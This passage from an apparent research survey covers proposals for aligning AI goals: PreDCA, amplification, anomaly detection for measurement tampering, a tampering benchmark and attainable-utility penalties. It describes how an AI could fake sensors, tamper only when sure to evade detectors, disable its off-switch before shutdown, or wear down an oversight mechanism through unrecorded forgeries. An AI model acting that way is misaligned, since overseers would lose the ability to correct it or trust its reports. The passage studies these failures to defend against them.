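Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is the most developed proposal of this kind. It uses her theory of uncertainty, infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and judges a plan by its worst expected value within the set (Kosoy, interviewed by Filan, 2022, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*). Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* applies this theory to hypotheses that cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform then picks out the programs that the physical world is running. Roughly, a program is running if the world would have to look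 different when the program's output was different.

PreDCA treats a person as one of these programs. To find its makers, the AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It has to distinguish the humans from the other candidates, and it rejects any hypothesis in which some candidate looks like a hostile simulator. It then infers what the humans want and pursues a combination of their goals.

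The inference assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want and that their goals are fairly simple. Let $\pi_H$ be the person's policy (what they would do in every situation) and $\pi$ a random one. For a candidate utility function $U$, the person's competence is

$$g(U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_H)\,\big],$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$. If only one random policy in a million would guard the diamond as well as the owner does, $g$ is about 20 bits. The probability of each candidate is then

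$$\Pr[U] \propto 2^{\,g(U) - K(U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. If "keep the diamond safe" takes 12 bits, its weight is about $2^{8}$, or 256. An equally well-served goal that takes 30 bits gets about $2^{-10}$.

A goal's score depends on how the random policies are chosen. If a person makes $n$ yes-or-no choices and all sequences are equally likely, only one in $2^n$ meets the goal "do exactly what this person does", so $g = n$. Once $n$ exceeds the number of bits it takes to describe the person, this useless goal gets a positive score that grows with $n$. Kosoy's later measure of agency, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), compares policies by the length of their descriptions. The useless goal takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, so its score stays around zero.

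*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also simplifies finding the person. The AI starts running in a room where the user can read everything on its terminal and it can watch the user through a camera. No other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI, so it can use that loop to identify the user and reject hypotheses that contain no such person or more than one. It infers goals only from the user as they were before it started, so it has no reason to change the user afterwards. Different hypotheses may still contain different users, and Kosoy suggests that these possible users could bargain over the AI's policy.

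*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) adapts these ideas to a planner like MuZero but with a larger learned model and a better search. The model is trained only to predict observations. A component called the Agentometer looks for computations inside it that pursue goals competently, and a classifier picks out the one that represents the person the AI should serve. Another component, the Utiliscope, infers that person's utility function with much the same formula. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted results score well under that function.

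| Proposal | How it finds the person | What the preference applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Narrow questions about predicted people | The next delegate, and finally the AI's action |
| PreDCA | Programs that could have prevented the AI, or the closest causal loop | The computations that the physical world runs |
| *Finding Goals in the World Model* | A classifier applied to goal-directed computations in the learned model | Sequences of the model's latent states |

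The last row is a reward on the latent state, like Hibbard's, except that nobody has to write it. But because the method favours simple goals, it can pick the wrong variable. Suppose that in the model's terms "the camera shows a diamond" takes 5 bits and "the diamond is there" takes 25. The first starts out favoured by a factor of $2^{20}$, and only the person's behaviour can overcome that, for example if they would open the vault whenever they doubted the camera. *Finding Goals in the World Model* lists this bias as a weakness. It also leaves open how long the sequences should be and, more seriously, how to find a "computation" in a neural network and swap it for another. So far its method has run only on a very small example.

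Kosoy and Appel avoid latent states because each hypothesis may describe the physical world in different terms, whereas programs and their outputs are the same in all of them. An agent that wanted diamonds would want certain simulations of the physics that defines a diamond to run. This avoids one form of the pointers problem, but in the original framework an agent could only want more computations to run, never fewer, so it couldn't want some kind of suffering not to happen. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.

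*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* also objects to the test for running programs. Suppose one program searches for a proof that some theory is consistent and another searches for a proof that it isn't. The result of one determines the result of the other. Even if only the first is running, a different output from the second would imply a different world, so the test counts both as running. The test detects which programs' results the world contains information about, which isn't quite the same as detecting which programs the world runs.

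### Would people accept the model?

Many people object that humans don't have utility functions. Kosoy answers that the Sun doesn't have an exact centre of mass either, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to it. Astronomers still use the concept successfully. She adds that asking which AI people ought to build already treats them as agents with values. These arguments justify using some approximation of a human utility function, but they don't show that this one identifies the right goals.

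A reluctant addict is a hard case. Everything the addict does is consistent with wanting the drug and being good at getting it, but also with wanting to stop and being bad at resisting. The formula ranks the first explanation higher because it assumes competence, although the addict would insist on the second.

Charlie Steiner makes the general objection in a comment on *Finding Goals in the World Model*. He argues that an AI should model people the way they want to be modelled, and that the most competent-looking agent in its predictions may not be a model they would accept. *Goodhart*, from his series on value learning, argues that inferring preferences always involves choosing a model of the person, and that people's own views should guide the choice. The AI might then need two models, an accurate one for planning and another that people accept as a description of themselves. But it has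 to interpret people somehow before it can learn how they want to be interpreted, and Steiner says he can't yet formalise this without hiding the hard parts in undefined functions.

Another commenter shows why the AI must also remain willing to ask people what they want. Suppose it is 60% sure that people want permanent artificial bliss. Imposing bliss is worth 100 if they want it and $-100$ if they don't, and leaving them alone has the opposite values. On average, imposing it is worth $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 100 = 20$, while asking first and doing what people say is worth 100. (The commenter gives 60 for asking, which doesn't fit the other numbers.) But suppose the AI scores every outcome with its present mixture of guesses, even after people answer. It then gives 20 to imposing bliss and $-20$ to leaving people alone, whatever they say. It therefore values asking at only $0.6 \times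 20 - 0.4 \times 20 = 4$, and imposes bliss without asking.

Delegation handles the addict better, because a delegate can say "I want to stop" and the AI has to predict that statement instead of explaining it away. It is also easier to manipulate, since anyone who changes the delegates changes the goal. PreDCA protects the goal by inferring it from the person as they were before the AI started. If that person valued being able to change their mind, the AI should respect that. But if the inference mistakes a prejudice for a value, the prejudice would stay in the goal even after the person had outgrown it.

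## Ways to avoid translating the model's state

Delegation needs a reporter that honestly translates the predictor's state, and inferring a person's goals from a learned model means finding the part of the model that represents that person. Both require matching parts of the model to human concepts. Other proposals try to avoid this matching. Designers could build the model from steps that people can read, reward good observations only when they come about in the usual way, or use the model's quantities without interpreting them.

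### Building the predictor from readable steps

In 2018 Christiano planned to build the predictor and the reward by amplification, hoping to get a safe system that would perform nearly as well as his benchmark design. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI model. Training teaches the model to produce the person's final answer directly, and the person then uses the improved model on harder questions.

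In the vault example, the question "What will the camera show at 3 a.m.?" might be broken into "Does this instruction write to the camera's memory?" and "If so, does the picture still depend on the light in the room?" The forecast would then rest on facts the owner can name, so a reward built the same way could score whether the diamond is in the vault instead of what the picture shows.

Christiano left several problems open. The model that learns to answer directly is a network that nobody can read, so he needed techniques that would reliably keep bad behaviour out of it. He also needed a definition of "bad" (his leading candidate was resistance to human correction) and a form of amplification that didn't add much overhead.

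The main objection is the amount of compute required. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, one forecast takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ questions at the lowest level. Training on the answers avoids repeating this for every plan, but it doesn't help where nobody knows a chain of readable steps. Some knowledge may take much less compute to acquire through gradient descent, as in the protein example from Christiano and colleagues, and a readable predictor given the same compute will then contain less knowledge.

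That isn't necessarily dangerous. If the readable predictor doesn't model some effect in the camera's transistors, nothing leads the planner to favor plans that exploit it. But people still have a reason to build an unreadable predictor instead.

### Searching for better beliefs

Imitative generalization searches for the changes to people's beliefs that most improve their predictions. It is an attempt to get the efficiency of gradient descent without giving up human understanding. Barnes uses photographs of dogs to explain a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

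Suppose the labelled photographs show huskies only on snow, and the new ones show some on grass. Two rules fit the labelled set equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with many white pixels in the lower half". An ordinary network may learn either. A person would find the first far more plausible, and the method uses that judgement. It looks for the instructions $z$ that score highest on

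$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability they would give the correct label $y_i$ for photograph $x_i$ if they believed the instructions. If people give the wolf rule a prior of one in a thousand and the pixel rule one in a billion (invented figures), the wolf rule scores a million times higher. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labelling. Since the search covers far more instructions than people could read, other models are used to approximate their judgements.

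In the vault example, $x$ would be a plan, $y$ the footage, and $z$ everything people ought to believe about cameras, thieves and transistors. As text, $z$ could be impossibly long, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes also considers letting $z$ be a network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears", so that people could leave some of the computation as a black box. But the notes might be wrong. Labelling the snow detector "husky" would fit the training photographs perfectly, and the only protection is that people would find it implausible for a husky detector to fire without any sign of ears or a tail. Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

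Even if the search worked, the winning beliefs might not include the concept of a diamond, which is why Christiano and colleagues gave up on getting labels this way. They compare the situation to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe. We could run it and watch ourselves walking around, and the right correspondence between the code and everyday objects might be obvious once somebody found it. But they want a procedure that recognises that correspondence in any model, and they don't have one, so the owner again needs a dictionary to translate the model's state.

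### Rewarding only the usual cause

The owner might not need to know how the model represents a diamond. On nights without tampering, some mechanism inside the model leads it to forecast a picture of a diamond. If a new plan produces the same forecast through a different mechanism, the owner can reject the plan. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes this approach.

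Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because the arrangement wasn't stable during the swap.

A real predictor will have many reasons for forecasting a diamond, and nobody knows which of them are bad. The Center's suggestion is to prepare the training examples so carefully that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the cases. If reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$, a set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" when

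$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\sum_k p_k.$$

The alarm sounds if any plausibly good set fails to explain the picture under the new plan. The invented shares below illustrate this with $\epsilon = 0.1\%$.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Training set with many robberies | Training set with few robberies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.94% |
| A defence stops the thief | 9.99% | 0.05% |
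| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If there are many robberies, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but not successful defence, so the system flags only tampering. If there are few, the set can leave out both, and the system flags a clever defence just as it flags a faked picture.

### Why harmless novelty sets off the alarm

The test can flag a harmless cause because it measures only whether the cause is familiar. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives an example in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond and the vault's AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is still there, but for an unusual reason. Matolcsi expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while former colleagues at the Center expect them only in stranger cases. Matolcsi says this disagreement is hard to settle without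 a working algorithm.

This could be a serious limitation, because people want powerful AI largely for things nobody has done before. In a comment on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Vaniver argues that the important cases are typically ones where we want something to happen for an unusual reason, and gives the example of finding a safe cancer cure.

One possible repair uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A new defence and an ordinary quiet night both affect the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond in place, while tampering affects each sensor separately. The owner could look for the latest common cause of the two readings and ignore what produced it. But a thief who tampers with both sensors is also a common cause of a sort, so the owner would have to check whether the readings agree because of the same common cause as in training. The Center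 has put this idea aside until it has a better account of explanations.

Matolcsi describes a later idea, which relies on tampering being fragile. If a plan fakes two cameras and the predictor leaves out the step that fakes the second, it should forecast a diamond on one screen and an empty pedestal on the other. Leaving out half of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but then both cameras show that it has gone. There are several difficulties:

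- A plan with 40 steps has more than a trillion subsets. (Matolcsi thinks a more efficient search could probably deal with this.)
- The AI might hire people to do the tampering, and half of the hiring plan may just produce no tampering at all.
- A robber may be trying to fake the cameras too. Half of an honest defence would then protect only some of the cameras, and the contradictory pictures would make the honest AI look guilty.

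The Center has no answer to the last of these.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into four tests for language models. Each example has several measurements and one underlying fact. The measurements always match the fact in trusted examples, but in untrusted ones they may all be positive when the fact is false, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. The detector has to tell fake positives from real ones without seeing any true labels for untrusted examples.

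| Test | Measurements | Underlying fact | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program prints the vault's shine, hardness and contents | A "Diamond" object is still in the vault | The program removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and rewrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An auditor checks a bank's website, phones the bank and studies transactions | An AI in the story really made its profit target | The AI forges the website and the records |
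| Text properties | An edited text contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | A certain condition held, which should trigger those edits | Other conditions triggered similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program passes its tests | The program is correct | A program meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are $1+1$ and $2+2$ |

The diamond test had 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% real positives. Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of finding the underlying fact in its activations:

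- **Evidence of tampering.** A probe learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of tampering that only partly worked.
- **Dirtiness.** A probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- **Concept erasure.** The researchers remove the direction in the activations that shows whether all the measurements are positive. They then train a probe on the trusted examples.
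- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** The model learns its overall verdict without the untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive, so that it doesn't learn to count successful tampering as success.

Each detector's score was its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. On the diamond test, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's summary, they came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but according to its main text, none did. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best, though it was far from perfect, and some baselines ranked the fakes above the real positives. That probe also beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, none of the new techniques helped, and the baselines did better. The model was also poor at predicting the measurements there, with an AUROC of 0.80 for whether all the tests would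 pass, compared with 0.93 for the equivalent prediction in the diamond test.

These results show that a detector can sometimes find tampering without labels for it. But no AI in the benchmark was trying to avoid detection, since Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering. They also used the true labels to decide which techniques to feature. The most successful probe depends on failed tampering attempts, and an AI that tampers only when it is sure to succeed wouldn't make any.

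### How far anomaly detection has come

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried many detectors on models like those Mallen and colleagues built. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, so the good results Mallen and colleagues reported don't seem to carry over reliably.

The Alignment Research Center's more ambitious version compares explanations of the network's behaviour. According to the Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm would use it rather than a person. The approach therefore doesn't need a dictionary to translate the model's state into human terms.

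Such explanations are still far off for useful models. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the Center's method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Using the compute needed for $N$ samples, it also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30% when they were a hundred times smaller than $1/N$. Sampling would usually have produced no examples of such events.

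But the method doesn't yet handle trained networks. Anomaly detection has progressed less. One Alignment Research Center researcher lists it as an optional part of the programme and writes that nobody has stated the hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano still believes that explanations would help to define rewards in terms of causes. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the Center has spent little time on this lately because finding any explanation at all is probably harder.

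### Using quantities that nobody has read

Attainable utility preservation uses arbitrary quantities to measure how much an action would change an agent's options. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start with a main reward $R$ that the designer may have got wrong, and add $N$ auxiliary rewards. For each auxiliary reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to earn if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that reward alone, with later earnings counting for less. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

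$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. Dividing by the total keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which this version takes to be positive.

Suppose the vault's AI can either lock the door or weld it shut, and three auxiliary rewards come from latent quantities that nobody has interpreted. The numbers are invented.

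| Action | Main reward | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $Q_3$ | Penalty | Score with $\lambda = 0.67$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the door | 0.90 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Weld the door shut | 1.00 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 0.60 |

The AI would weld the door on the main reward alone, but the penalty makes it lock the door instead. Welding closes off so many options that the change is measurable even with arbitrary rewards, and any $\lambda$ above about 0.18 reverses the choice.

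The rise in $Q_3$ adds as much to the penalty for welding as an equal fall would. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because they want people to be able to correct the agent, and an agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal.

They tested the method in small grid worlds where an agent could, for instance, push a crate irreversibly into a corner on the way to its goal. The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough to avoid side effects. If the values of different rewards were unrelated, the researchers would have needed a huge number of random rewards before one happened to discourage side effects. They conclude that the ability to pursue one goal is often connected with the ability to pursue others.

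Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines this work with a 2020 follow-up in much larger worlds based on the Game of Life. In the follow-up, Turner and two co-authors trained an autoencoder to compress each observation into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without anyone having to say what it meant. The agents performed modestly worse but still completed their tasks, and they avoided many of the side effects that ordinary agents caused.

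So an uninterpreted latent quantity can be useful in a reward, but only to discourage change. The main reward still has to specify that the diamond should be on the pedestal. If the main reward depends on the camera, as in the earlier example, tampering earns 0.999 and honest guarding earns 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty makes guarding score higher only if tampering changes the agent's options more than guarding does, by at least $0.049/0.67$, or about 7% of the total. Swapping one small stone for another and playing a recording might change them far less than that.

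Comparing with inaction can also penalise the AI for guarding the diamond. If the thief would succeed while the AI did nothing, the AI incurs no penalty for allowing the theft, but is penalised for stopping it if any auxiliary reward depends on the diamond. Comparing with the starting state would avoid this but would also penalise the AI for ordinary changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

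The basic method also misses delayed effects. In one test, the agent had two steps to disable its off-switch before people shut it down. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts for 0.996 as much as the one before. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. The agent failed this test. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model to compare longer futures instead.

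Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the $Q_i$ with any scores that weaker overseers give to an action, and adjust the caution automatically. After each action,

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed harm from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the tolerated average and $\eta$ is the step size. They prove that the average observed harm stays near or below the target in the long run, provided that enough caution makes the agent safe. In coding tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to its target. But the guarantee covers only harm that somebody records. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, every successful forgery would count as a safe night and lower $\lambda$ by 0.005, making the next forgery slightly easier to choose.

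### What each approach would miss

| Approach | What it assumes | What it costs | Tampering it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable steps or better beliefs | People can express what the predictor needs to know in concepts they already use | Possibly much more training, or weaker forecasts | Tricks that depend on knowledge outside those concepts |
| The usual cause | The training examples are almost free of tampering, and an algorithm can compare causes | Large explanations that nobody can yet produce, and the loss of harmless new plans | Tricks already present in the training examples, or too similar in mechanism to honest guarding |
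| Unread auxiliary rewards | Harmful actions noticeably change the ability to pursue other goals | Extra training and less ambitious plans | Small tricks that leave most options open |

A designer could combine the penalty with an anomaly detector. An agent that avoids large changes should produce fewer strange but harmless plans, and so fewer false alarms, while the detector might flag a small forgery that the penalty doesn't prevent. The combination would suit a vault whose owner mostly wants things to stay as they are, but it would be much less useful to someone looking for a cancer cure, who needs the system to do something new.
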